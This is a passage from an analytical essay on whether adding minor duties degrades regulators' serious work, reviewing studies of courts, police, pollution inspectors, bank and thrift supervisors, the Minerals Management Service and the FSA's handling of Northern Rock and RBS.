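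Fewer reversals do not necessarily mean worse decisions. Huang points out that an appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is time to think, so a court with less time may be wise to defer more, and some of the reversals it would otherwise have made might have been mistakes. A busy regulator could likewise defer to a firm's own safety engineers, but this is riskier because the firm, unlike a trial judge, has a stake in the outcome.

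The study has a larger weakness as a test of the claim about catastrophic risk, because the immigration cases were not minor. An asylum seeker who loses an appeal may face far worse than a company that loses a contract dispute. The study therefore shows that compulsory cases can displace unrelated work when resources are nearly fixed, but not that trivial cases displace grave ones. Huang also left out criminal appeals because the law on sentencing was changing. Many of the courts prioritize appeals by people in custody, so without these cases he could not test whether the courts protected the work they considered most urgent.

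### Taking a minor duty away

If minor duties displace serious work, removing one should free time for that work. London's police tried this in the borough of Lambeth from July 2001, when they stopped arresting people for possessing small amounts of cannabis. Officers instead confiscated the drug, recorded the offence and gave a warning. They had complained that cannabis arrests took considerable time and kept them from street crime, hard drugs and emergency calls. Some had long dealt with users informally, but after a disciplinary case they feared punishment for it. The scheme in effect gave them permission to use this discretion.

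Adda, McConnell and Rasul (2014), in *Crime and the Depenalization of Cannabis Possession*, compared Lambeth with the other 31 London boroughs from April 1998 to January 2006. For each kind of crime, they estimated an equation of the form

ln y = β₀P + β₁LP + β₂A + β₃LA + controls

where y is the number of recorded offences per 1,000 adults. P is 1 during the 13 months of the scheme, A is 1 in the years after it, L is 1 for Lambeth, and each is otherwise 0. The terms with β₀ and β₂ capture changes across London, while β₁ and β₃ capture the additional change in Lambeth during and after the scheme. The controls allow for lasting differences between boroughs and for their unemployment and population.

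Adda and colleagues report that all crime not involving drugs fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the rest of London (β₃ = −0.094). Arrests for these crimes, as a share of recent offences, rose by 28.4 per cent. The police seem to have spent less of the freed time on hard drugs. Supply offences fell after the scheme, but arrest rates for them did not change significantly, and possession offences rose by 12 per cent.

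The police appear to have done their other work better after dropping a minor duty. Recorded crime fell significantly in five of the seven non-drug categories, most clearly in offences such as burglary and criminal damage. It did not fall significantly for violence and sexual offences, probably the most serious of the seven.

The timing also weakens this explanation. Non-drug crime in Lambeth fell significantly relative to the rest of London only after the scheme ended in July 2002. By then, officers were again making arrests for about the same share of recorded possession offences as before the scheme, and the number of those offences had risen by about 69 per cent. A much smaller share of arrests led to a charge, so the police may still have saved some time on paperwork, but probably not much on the street.

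The size of the effect raises a similar doubt. Before the scheme, Lambeth's police recorded about 146 drug offences a month, of which about 80 were for cannabis possession (60 per cent concerned cannabis, and 91 per cent of those were for possession). Drug offences made up 3 per cent of all recorded crime, so a fall of 9.4 per cent in the rest would be more than 400 offences a month. The police would have had to prevent about five other offences for every possession case they handled more lightly, which seems like a lot.

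Additional officers could explain part of the fall in non-drug crime. The number of officers in Lambeth grew by 13.2 per cent between January 2002 and March 2006. Using an estimate by Draca and colleagues that crime falls by about 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in police, Adda and colleagues calculate that this growth would have reduced non-drug crime by about 4 per cent. They consider even that too high, because police numbers grew slightly faster across London as a whole. Arrest rates rose for nearly every kind of non-drug crime, as one would expect if officers were giving these crimes more attention.

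Residents were probably worse off even though other crime fell. Recorded cannabis offences were 61 per cent higher in the years after the scheme, relative to the rest of London, and the local press reported that buyers were coming from elsewhere. House prices fell by 5 per cent compared with other boroughs. Almost all of this loss was in the neighbourhoods with the most drug crime, where prices fell by 13.4 per cent. Adda and colleagues put the total loss in property value at £200 million or more. They use house prices to measure welfare because prices should reflect everything buyers like or dislike about an area, including things that crime figures miss.

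A regulator that drops its minor cases may therefore do its other work better and still leave the public worse off. However, people could travel to Lambeth from other boroughs to buy cannabis, and Adda and colleagues' model suggests that a citywide policy would have kept many of the gains with less of the harm. A national regulator that ignored minor breaches would not have this problem, though the firms it already oversees might commit more breaches.

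### What inspectors lose when they cannot choose

The invented regulator did much better when it could choose which complaints to pursue. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives an idea of how much this choice helps. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen industrial plants. The sample was 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial.

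The extra inspections were meant to bring plants up to the minimum number the rules already required. That minimum did not depend on how much a plant was likely to pollute, so in this respect the rules resembled a duty to act.

The experiment raised the usual measures of an inspectorate's activity. Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, and compliance rose only slightly.

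The likely reason is that the regulator was already visiting the worst plants. Suppose it makes 100 inspections a year at 100 plants, 5 of which are extreme polluters. It visits each of those 5 ten times and makes the other 50 visits to the remaining 95 plants. One more visit to every plant would double inspections to 200 but raise visits to the worst plants only from 50 to 55. The other 95 additional visits would go to plants where there is little to find.

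These numbers are invented, but the actual pattern was similar. Duflo and colleagues built a model of how the regulator chooses plants to inspect and how plants respond, and used the experiment to estimate it. This would have been hard without random inspections, because a regulator visits dirty plants more often and a simple comparison could make inspections appear to cause pollution. The researchers found that half the plants received less than one inspection a year under the regulator's own plan, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

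In the model, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of inspections, a regulator that had to choose plants at random would need about 300 inspections to cut pollution as much as it could with 100 at plants it chose itself.

Duflo and colleagues also estimated, in the earlier version, that a random inspection in the treatment group cost the average plant about half as much as an ordinary one. The regulator largely reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and random visits were less likely to reach those plants. A legislature that counted inspections and citations would not have seen any of this.

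Discretion was very valuable in Gujarat even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted. This is encouraging for regulators of rare harms. But a plant that pollutes heavily tends to do so day after day, and an inspector can measure it. Someone deciding which AI model or drilling rig to examine can't measure the chance of a disaster in the same way. Their choices may still be better than random ones, but probably not by a factor of three.

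The experiment measured what additional inspections achieve but not what other work staff gave up to carry them out, so it does not test displacement. It does show that a compulsory schedule can waste much of the time it takes up. A regulator that has to meet such a schedule within a fixed budget would lose hours it could have spent on the worst firms, and would get less from the hours it spent on the others.

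### Whether weaker supervision leads to harm

Even if minor duties displace serious work, the lost work might not have prevented much harm. The best evidence comes from American savings institutions, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In the 1980s, the government ordered the office that supervised thrifts in several southern states to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision department quit rather than move. Only two of the remaining 11 were field agents, and between them they had to monitor almost 500 institutions.

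Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, found that weaker supervision led thrifts in these states to make riskier loans, grow faster and rely more on low-quality capital to absorb losses. The thrifts also became more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because the authorities took longer to close insolvent institutions.

Something else in the region could have caused the failures. Texas depended heavily on oil, and the oil price collapsed in 1986. Manela (2018), in slides on *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, notes that a bad economy could increase risk and reduce supervision at the same time. However, Kandrac and Schlusche report in a 2018 version of the paper that similar institutions under a different supervisor did not show the same patterns. A regional slump should have affected those institutions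 too, which makes this explanation less convincing.

Kandrac and Schlusche also found, in the 2017 version of their paper, that the affected thrifts stopped taking additional risk when supervision returned. Recruitment in Dallas was slow, and in 1986 the national board brought in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks of intensive examinations, according to their slides. The examiners' arrival would not have ended an oil slump, which suggests that the slump does not explain the thrifts' earlier risk-taking.

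This is the only one of the six studies in which a loss of supervision led to something like the harm the supervisor existed to prevent. Researchers could detect this effect because there were hundreds of thrifts and many failed. They could not have counted disasters this way with a few dozen reactors or a handful of AI companies. But the riskier loans and rapid growth were visible before the failures, so they are a good example of precursors that plausibly share causes with the harm.

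Two features of the case probably made the effect larger than it would be for most regulators of catastrophic risk. The office lost 77 per cent of its supervisory staff, whereas compulsory complaints took 47 per cent of the hours the invented regulator had for serious work. The thrifts' owners could also profit from a gamble while deposit insurance covered much of the loss if it failed. A firm whose plant might explode has more reason to be careful when the inspectors leave, though it would not bear all the losses from a disaster either.

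Losing staff also differs somewhat from gaining duties. The examiners who left Little Rock took their knowledge of the thrifts with them, whereas staff who move from evaluations to complaints still work for the regulator, and their managers can move them back in an emergency. On the other hand, the staff shortage in Dallas was obvious to everyone, and the board in Washington eventually acted. If a regulator keeps all its staff but spends more of their time on complaints, its superiors may never see a reason to step in.

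### Which work managers protect

The immigration surge left the appeals courts little choice about which cases to take, but the evidence suggests that managers who can choose often protect the work they consider most serious. Nguyen (2021), in *The Effectiveness of White-Collar Crime Enforcement*, studied the Federal Bureau of Investigation after the September 11 attacks, when it moved agents to counter-terrorism. Some field offices shifted more than others, and Nguyen used the size of the local Muslim population as a proxy for how strongly the new priorities were likely to affect each area.

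Nguyen found that enforcement against white-collar crime fell significantly more at the field offices that shifted their attention to counter-terrorism. White-collar crime, including wire fraud and illegal insider trading, then rose more in the areas those offices covered. This is consistent with weaker deterrence as well as fewer cases. However, areas with large Muslim populations tend to be big cities, where fraud may have changed after 2001 for other reasons.

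Like the food inspectorate that had to prepare for deliberate poisoning, the Bureau gave up ordinary work for a grave new duty. The claim predicts displacement in the opposite direction, and this case is little evidence of what the Bureau would have done if Congress had instead ordered it to investigate every report of a minor crime, such as bicycle theft.

*Feds' White Collar Crime Enforcement 'Retreat' Raises Alarms* (Bantz, 2026) describes reports that the Trump administration diverted about 25,000 federal agents to immigration enforcement in 2025, including some who had investigated financial crime. Fines for breaches of money-laundering rules fell by 54 per cent that year, and investigations of tax schemes fell by 63 per cent. This shift is harder to classify, because whether serious work gave way to minor work depends on one's view of immigration. There is also no comparison group,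 and an administration that cared less about financial crime might have fined fewer companies even if it had kept all its agents in place.

The Federal Reserve's bank supervisors are closer to regulators of catastrophic risk, since the failure of a very large bank can bring down others. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022), in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, used records of the supervisors' working hours to estimate how much supervision reduces a bank's risk and how much weight the supervisors gave to each bank. The weights are inferred from the supervisors' choices. If they spend an hour at a large bank when it would reduce risk more at a small one, they must care more about the large one.

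Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervision significantly reduces risk. Supervision has large economies of scale, so a bank ten times as large needs less than ten times the hours. Even allowing for this, supervisors gave disproportionate weight to large banks, especially after the 2008 financial crisis, when they moved hours towards large banks. That shift increased the average risk across all banks because smaller banks received less attention.

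Accepting a higher average risk can be worthwhile if it makes a disaster less likely. A supervisor may worry less about a hundred small banks that are each slightly more likely to fail than about one giant bank whose failure could bring down the financial system. So these supervisors, like the FBI, seem to have put the serious cases first. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim, in which regulators drift towards minor cases whenever they can.

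The study by Eisenbach and colleagues is weaker evidence about quiet periods, because the clearest shift came just after a crisis, when nobody needed to persuade supervisors that large banks could fail. The supervisors also did not have to answer thousands of complaints from small banks' customers before they could look at a large bank. Eisenbach and colleagues also estimate that an extra hour of supervision was highly valuable around the crisis because staff time was scarce. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that limits on staff time had large effects on how banks fared. The supervisors' good priorities therefore did not make up for the shortage of time.

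### How much of the claim the studies test

The claim is that a regulator's work on serious cases gets worse when legislators add minor duties but its resources stay the same. None of the six studies tests this whole claim for a regulator of catastrophic risk.

Huang's study comes closest, because the courts received a flood of new cases without more judges, and their scrutiny of other cases appears to have weakened. One could combine it with Kandrac and Schlusche's study to argue that compulsory cases reduce other work and that less supervision then increases danger. The step between those two claims is weak, because a regulator with many minor cases might take the time from its less important work, as the FBI and the Federal Reserve did, and leave its serious work almost untouched.

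| Study | Were minor duties added? | Did resources stay the same? | Did serious work get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang: US appeals courts | Compulsory cases were, but they were not minor | Nearly | Scrutiny of civil appeals fell; the effect on accuracy is unknown |
| Adda and colleagues: police in Lambeth | No, the police dropped one | No, police numbers rose, as they did across London | No; other crime fell, but violence and sexual offences did not fall significantly |
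| Duflo and colleagues: pollution inspectors in Gujarat | No, random inspections were | Not tested | Not tested; random inspections achieved a third as much as chosen ones |
| Nguyen: the FBI after 2001 | No, a grave duty grew | Not tested; agents moved between tasks | No, ordinary work did |
| Kandrac and Schlusche: thrift supervisors | No | No, most supervisory staff left | Yes, and more thrifts failed |
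| Eisenbach and colleagues: Federal Reserve supervisors | No | Not tested, but staff time was scarce around 2008 | No, hours moved towards the largest banks |

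## Comparisons across agencies and the offshore drilling regulator

Researchers can also test the claim by comparing many agencies to see whether those with broader mandates perform worse. They need a performance measure that suits agencies as different as a safety inspectorate and a grant-making body. The US government produced one in the 2000s.

### How the government scored its own programmes

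In 2002 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, began using the Program Assessment Rating Tool. President George W. Bush wanted budget decisions to depend more on results. OMB's examiners worked with staff from each agency to score federal programmes on their purpose and design, planning, management and results. Results made up half of the grade. By early 2007 the examiners had rated about 1,000 programmes, covering about 96 per cent of the government. The ratings continued until the end of 2008.

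Carrigan's doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), the basis for his 2017 book of the same name, used the scores to test whether regulators with other jobs do worse than agencies that only regulate or don't regulate at all. He used only the results scores, because a well-designed programme can still achieve little. His data covered 1,062 programmes at 144 agencies, and he gave each agency the average score of its programmes, weighted by funding. He called an agency a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as grants, loans or research.

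The 38 multiple-purpose regulators averaged 47.9 out of 100. The 95 agencies that did not regulate averaged 56.2, and the 11 that only regulated averaged 63.3.

Some of this gap might reflect money or politics, so Carrigan estimated it again, controlling for each agency's total funding and political leaning. The measure of political leaning came from a survey in which academics, journalists and think-tank staff rated agencies from liberal to conservative. Multiple-purpose regulators still scored about 9.5 points lower, or a fifth of their average score. The gap was the same size when he controlled for funding and compared agencies only with others in the same department.

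The standard error was 3.6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 17 points. Funding, politics and the mixing of functions together explained only 11 per cent of the variation in scores. A broad mandate was therefore far from the main reason some agencies did badly.

Carrigan also checked whether combining any two kinds of work would lower the scores. He tested six other types of programme, and only agencies that combined services delivered directly by federal employees with other work scored significantly lower.

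### How far to trust the comparison

The scores are budget officials' opinions, not records of harm, and politics seems to have influenced them. Agencies that were more conservative, by roughly the distance from the Department of Labor to the Department of the Interior, tended to score about 11 points higher, a larger difference than the gap Carrigan was studying. He controls for political leaning and argues that random errors by examiners would make a gap harder to detect but wouldn't create one.

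Regulators of rare disasters are harder to evaluate, because an examiner could easily take a year without a disaster as a sign that the regulator had met its goals.

Congress may also give two poorly matched tasks to an agency that is already weak, or combine two tasks because they are hard to do well separately. Multiple-purpose regulators would then score low even if combining the tasks did no harm.

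Carrigan addresses one version of this problem, in which the government tends to break up its worst multiple-purpose regulators. The survivors would then look better than the whole group, and his estimate would be too small. But this argument doesn't cover agencies that were already weak when they received the extra task. To account for those, he would have had to track agencies as they gained and lost functions. He couldn't do so because OMB updated only some of its ratings each year and the data don't show when a programme left an agency.

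An agency's average score can also hide poor performance in its safety work. Suppose an agency spends $90 million on grants that score 60 and $10 million on safety inspections that score 20. Its overall score, weighted by spending, is 56, which looks respectable. Carrigan's separate scores for regulatory and other programmes are therefore more useful. At multiple-purpose regulators, the regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2. If the other work had displaced regulation, the regulatory programmes would probably have scored clearly lower.

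### Unclear goals and conflicting goals

Scholars of public administration usually attribute the poor performance of agencies with many tasks to "goal ambiguity", meaning that staff are unsure what the agency is trying to achieve or which aim comes first. Chun and Rainey published the first large studies of it in 2005, using the plans and reports that 115 federal agencies had sent to Congress. They measured how hard an agency's mission was to understand, how much leeway there was in turning it into instructions, how much room there was to dispute whether the agency was succeeding, and how unclear its priorities were.

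They compared these measures with survey data on management quality, customer satisfaction, work quality and productivity. According to Jung's *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (2009), their results broadly supported the theory that vaguer goals go with worse performance, which earlier studies had mostly failed to confirm. Jung then measured performance less subjectively, by the share of programme goals that each of 97 agencies achieved. Agencies whose programmes had vaguer targets and deadlines achieved a smaller share of their goals. However, an agency can also raise this share by setting easy goals.

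Carrigan used government surveys that more than 200,000 federal employees answered in 2006 and again in 2008. At multiple-purpose regulators, 29.1 per cent of respondents strongly agreed with the statement "I know how my work relates to the agency's goals and priorities", compared with 32.3 per cent at other agencies. Agencies whose staff were clearer about this tended to score higher. But controlling for clarity reduced the penalty for mixing functions only from 9.5 points to 8.2. When Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, clarity made no significant difference and the penalty was again about 9.5 points.

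So confusion among staff explains at most a small part of the gap. Carrigan suspects that difficulty coordinating different kinds of work explains some of the rest.

Carrigan offered a more specific explanation six years later in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018). It found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. This conflict left staff less certain of the agency's priorities. The Social Security Administration, one of his examples, at first paid pensions to grateful clients. When the government also told it to judge claims for disability benefits, its staff came into conflict with people who had once supported them.

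More staff would relieve an overload of minor cases, but they wouldn't ease the conflict between promoting a company and policing it. Minor cases also don't usually require a regulator to help the firms it oversees. An office that tests AI models would have this conflict if it were part of a ministry responsible for promoting the AI industry. Handling complaints about chatbots as well as testing models wouldn't create the conflict, although the office might not have enough time for both jobs.

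Carrigan's earlier categories lead to the same conclusion. A regulator responsible for both reactor accidents and misleading electricity bills would count as an agency that only regulates, so the low scores of multiple-purpose regulators are not good evidence that minor duties do damage. Agencies that only regulate had the highest average score, but there were only 11 of them and the data don't show how many had minor duties, so this is hardly evidence that minor duties are harmless. The 2018 result gives slightly more support to the claim that minor duties do damage, since conflicts only "largely" explain why agencies with more programmes do worse, and overload could account for part of the rest.

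### The Minerals Management Service

The best-known American example of a regulator with conflicting missions is the Minerals Management Service, a Department of the Interior agency with about 1,600 employees. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, regulated their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and announced he would divide it into three.

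Most commentators agreed with him. Strict regulation would slow production and thereby reduce revenue, so an agency responsible for all three had a reason to be lenient. *Mission Fissures*, a Government Executive column published soon after the explosion, compared the agency with the former Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had tried to welcome legal immigrants while keeping others out and seemed unable to do either well.

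Interior's inspector general also found misconduct. A 2008 report said that staff who sold the oil and gas that companies handed over as royalties had accepted meals, parties and trips from the industry. A 2010 report found that staff in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who oversaw drilling in the Gulf, had accepted lunches from people at the companies and gone hunting and fishing with them. But one of the Lake Charles staff said that almost all the inspectors had once worked on the same platforms, and that some had known their industry contacts all their lives. An agency responsible only for safety could have hired the same inspectors and had the same problem.

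Carrigan argues that collecting revenue had little to do with the agency's laxity. Interior Secretary James Watt created the agency in 1982 because the US Geological Survey, a scientific body, collected royalties so poorly that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year. To keep scientific work from crowding out revenue collection again, the new agency put them in separate divisions. In 2008, 56 per cent of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and less than 1 per cent in Louisiana, while 69 per cent of its engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5 per cent in Colorado.

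The divisions may even have been too separate. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the offshore staff did not pass companies' corrected production figures on to the people who checked royalties. If the inspectors had been lenient to raise revenue, they would probably have taken more care to collect it. However, senior officials oversaw both divisions, and Carrigan accepts that some of them might have weighed revenue against safety.

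The agency had little to gain from letting companies drill, although critics also objected that Congress let it keep part of its income from leases. The money it kept came from rents that ended once a lease began producing oil, and Congress fixed the maximum in advance.

The conflict between leasing and safety is harder to dismiss, because the offshore division handled both. The agency began discussing safety management with the industry in 1991, but the resulting practices stayed voluntary until after the disaster. Some of its scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled them when they warned of environmental risks.

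Carrigan accepts that the structure allowed development to take priority over safety, but he attributes the outcome mainly to politics. From the mid-1990s, Congress, the White House and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. Before then, priorities had been different under the same structure. Between 1983 and 1996, Congress cut the regulatory programme by an average of about 2 per cent a year, compared with 6 per cent for leasing and environmental work and 7 per cent for the programme to find oil and gas. Carrigan doesn't claim that the agency regulated well, and he notes that a low rate of spills before 2010 might have hidden serious dangers.

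### When combining tasks is better than dividing them

Watt had a good reason for putting leasing and safety together. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management prepared and sold offshore leases, and the Geological Survey supervised them. The two agencies argued over jurisdiction, duplicated some work and neglected other work. In the new offshore division, staff could use a single environmental study to help decide both which areas to lease and how to regulate drilling.

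Carrigan turned this trade-off into a formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017). In the model, an agency with competing missions has less clear priorities, but dividing the missions between agencies makes the underlying tasks harder to coordinate. Combining the missions can therefore be better when those tasks depend heavily on one another. In *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), an interview for Policy Perspectives, he discussed the need to resist the urge to reorganise an agency after a disaster.

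This is compatible with the low scores of multiple-purpose regulators. Suppose a combined agency scores 48 and the average single-purpose agency scores 57. If the combined agency's tasks need unusually close coordination, splitting it might produce two agencies that each score 45 rather than 57.

The argument is much weaker for minor cases unrelated to a regulator's serious work. Offshore inspectors need to know what a lease allows, but someone testing an AI model for dangerous abilities seldom needs to know about billing complaints against its developer.

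### Staff, budgets and attention

The agency's staffing and budgets fit the claim about displacement better than they fit the usual story of conflicting missions. Over the 15 years to 1997, the offshore division's budget fell by 38 per cent after inflation, and the regulatory programme within it lost 24 per cent. The revenue division's budget grew by almost 50 per cent between 1983 and 2002.

| | Revenue division | Offshore division |
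|---|---|---|
| Staff in 1983 | 466 | almost 1,100 |
| Staff in 1997 | 691 | 853 |
| GAO reports mainly about its work, 1986–2009 | 34 | 7 |

Congress seems to have sent money to the division whose failures it could see, since people complain when they don't receive their royalties. In one case, the Bureau of Indian Affairs asked the agency to review the accounts of 11 Native American landowners. Seventeen months later, it had finished three reviews, which showed that the owners were due another $59,000. Some landowners later camped outside the bureau's office in protest.

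Carrigan found that in the six years from 1984 to 2009 when the House oversight committee questioned the agency about revenue, the revenue division's budget grew by about $9.4 million more per year than the offshore division's. In the other 20 years, their budget growth did not differ significantly. He presents this as evidence that the two divisions competed for money rather than working together to raise revenue. One would also expect this pattern if work with visible failures draws resources away from preventing rare disasters.

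However, this evidence for displacement is weaker than it looks. Carrigan estimated that, until 1997, each additional dollar for the revenue division was associated with about $2.10 less for the offshore division. A simple transfer of money can't explain a loss twice as large as the gain, and in only 27 annual budgets, two unrelated trends in opposite directions could produce a similar result. The offshore division also had less work in some areas. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, President George H. W. Bush banned new drilling along most of the Pacific coast and in parts of the Atlantic and the Gulf, and the agency later closed its Atlantic office.

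Congress also protected safety work to some extent. Between 1983 and 1996 the regulatory programme lost 22 per cent of its staff, compared with 35 per cent for leasing and environmental work and 44 per cent for the search for oil and gas. There is also no comparable regulator without a revenue division, so it is unclear how much Congress would have cut anyway.

The offshore division's budget recovered after 1997, when Congress let it spend some of the rents on its core work. By 2009 the regulatory programme had 28 per cent more money, but the division as a whole had roughly the same number of staff as in 1997. Meanwhile, its work had become more difficult. A 1995 law excused companies from royalties on many deep-water leases until the leases had produced a substantial amount of oil and gas. The average depth of the water above the Gulf's producing wells increased by less than 4 feet a month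 in the five years before the law and by almost 18 feet a month in the five years after it.

The safety staff were probably overstretched by 2010, but new minor duties don't seem to have been the cause in the 13 years before that. The industry moved into more dangerous water, and Congress paid little attention to whether the regulator could keep up. Apart from budget hearings, the agency's officials testified at 21 congressional hearings on offshore regulation between 1982 and 1993, at two from 1994 to 1997 and at none from 1998 to 2009.

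## Inquiries into regulators that missed a disaster

The Minerals Management Service had to promote drilling as well as police it. Two other regulators that missed a disaster had a mix of work closer to the one in the claim, with many small harms and a few potentially enormous ones. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) oversaw both the soundness of banks and how tens of thousands of firms treated their customers. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces rules to prevent both ordinary workplace injuries, such as falls, and refinery explosions. Official investigators examined the FSA's work after two banks failed in 2007 and 2008, and OSHA's after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005.

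### How the FSA supervised two banks

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, ran short of funds in September 2007 and needed an emergency loan from the Bank of England. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008), a panel at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) had decided 18 months earlier that Northern Rock merited the lightest form of supervision, and had lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three.

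The Financial Services Authority's (FSA's) internal auditors examined its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. According to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*, they found that too few people worked on the bank, senior managers were not engaged enough and some key meetings went unrecorded. Supervisors had also paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets worsened. *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), a report by the FSA's board, adds that supervisors held only eight scheduled meetings with Northern Rock in those 31 months, and that responsibility for the bank passed between three departments.

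Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was a far larger bank, with 226,400 employees and a presence in more than 50 countries by the end of 2007. In October 2008 it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England, and the government then put in £45.5 billion of capital. The FSA had seven people supervising RBS in January 2005, including a manager. In February 2007 it merged them with the team for Barclays, another large British bank. RBS's half of the merged team had five people that September, while RBS was bidding for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and four and a half in October. One person covered the investment banking business of both RBS and Barclays. When that person left in September, a colleague added the work to existing duties until a replacement arrived the following April. By June 2011 a team of 23 supervised only RBS.

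The supervisors held 119 scheduled meetings with RBS between January 2005 and its failure, about one every 12 days. The average for the five largest retail banking groups was 204, but RBS had slightly more than average when unscheduled meetings are included (511 against 472). RBS failed even though it received far more attention than Northern Rock, as one would expect of a bank its size.

The FSA's mandate was equally broad when it supervised Northern Rock and RBS. Its auditors found that the supervision of Northern Rock fell short of the FSA's own standards, which suggests that poor management was more to blame than the mandate. The RBS supervisors had mostly done what their superiors expected, so RBS is the better case for studying whether the FSA's other duties had distorted those expectations.

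### Treating Customers Fairly

Prudential supervision concerns whether a bank has enough capital and liquid assets to survive, while conduct supervision concerns how it treats its customers. At the FSA, the same team did both. In late 2003 the FSA launched a conduct programme called Treating Customers Fairly. Firms had to show, through extensive documents and real examples, that they treated customers fairly at every stage from product design to after-sale administration. Supervisors then had to review the documents and visit the firms.

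The Financial Services Authority concludes that conduct work took up a lot of the RBS team's time while the risks to the bank's soundness were growing rapidly, but it doesn't estimate the hours lost. Elsewhere it describes only a "danger" that conduct work would divert the team. Funds Europe, a trade magazine, quoted the blunter admission that the FSA had been "too focused on conduct regulation at the time".

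Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics and received 110 items from the chief executive and 229 from the director responsible for large retail banks. Only seven of these 400 entries concerned the soundness of banks. Two of the seven were about the rival bids by Barclays and RBS for ABN AMRO, and in those the board considered how the British and Dutch regulators would divide their responsibilities, not whether the bidders were taking too much risk. Some directors later recalled informal discussions of banking risks that were not recorded in the minutes, and said they had thought the risks manageable.

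The conduct programme also influenced what supervisors thought of the bank. They based their views of RBS's senior managers largely on how well those managers engaged with the FSA's priorities at the time, which were Treating Customers Fairly and Basel II, a new set of international rules on bank capital. In October 2007, a month after Northern Rock's rescue and just after RBS had completed its part in the purchase of ABN AMRO, the FSA told RBS that it had earned a "regulatory dividend", meaning lighter supervision as a reward for good controls and cooperation. The number of problems RBS had to fix had fallen from 42 in 2005 to 16.

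The minor cases only took up time at the hypothetical regulator with 3,000 complaints. At the FSA, they may also have made staff less suspicious, because a bank that behaved well on the minor matter looked safe. A regulator of AI models could make the same mistake if it judged developers by how promptly they dealt with consumer complaints.

RBS is still an imperfect example of the claim. Parliament had given the FSA both kinds of work from the outset, and the FSA itself chose to start Treating Customers Fairly after firms had sold people unsuitable pensions and mortgage products. The harm to those customers was not trivial. The case shows that managers with discretion can shift their attention away from rare disasters without any new legal duty. The FSA's leaders turned their attention to customers in the calm before the 2008 crisis because they believed the banks were safe, whereas the Federal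 Reserve's supervisors moved their hours towards the largest banks after the crisis.

The prudential work had probably never been strong either. The FSA's senior managers had deliberately given low priority to supervising liquidity, a bank's ability to meet its payments as they fall due. The FSA's prudential specialists spent much of their time in 2006 and 2007 on Basel II, and the board's report concludes that this did not make RBS significantly more robust. Although Basel II was serious work, protecting it from minor duties would have achieved little.

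### A light touch by choice

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) did not regard its small teams as a problem. In May 2005 Prime Minister Tony Blair expressed concern that heavy-handed supervision was holding back business. The FSA's report on RBS describes the reply from Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman. He gave the team supervising the giant bank HSBC, which had only six people, as an example of the FSA's proportionate approach, and assured Blair that American regulators used many times more staff on banks of similar size. Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, wanted "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

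The FSA similarly cut the team supervising RBS. In 2006 its managers adopted a policy of "fewer, better staff", which put more senior people in charge of large banks but gave them smaller teams. Some supervisors then left the RBS team in 2007 to help with the wider market crisis.

Most regulators and central bankers also believed that financial innovation had made banks safer, and the international capital rules let RBS borrow far too much relative to its capital. The board's report blames RBS's management above all, for decisions such as buying ABN AMRO after the bank had given it only "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information.

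Given the FSA's outlook, more supervisors would not necessarily have made RBS safer. In 2005 the supervision team identified the size and growth of the bank's commercial property lending as a key risk. It considered imposing a limit but decided, in line with the FSA's philosophy, that growth was a matter for RBS's board. The review found no sign that anyone had turned down the team's requests for specialist help, and the team used specialists less than teams supervising comparable banks did. Extra staff might well have spent their time on Basel II and Treating Customers Fairly.

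A larger team could still have made some difference. The team was too small to examine the bank's controls in detail unless something had already gone wrong, so it missed serious weaknesses in how the investment bank measured and reported its risks. A second investment banking supervisor might have found some of them. In 2010 and 2011, more than 50 supervisors and specialists took part in a single assessment of RBS. By then the FSA had changed its philosophy as well as its staffing, so staffing alone doesn't explain the improvement.

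### Why injury rates missed the danger at Texas City

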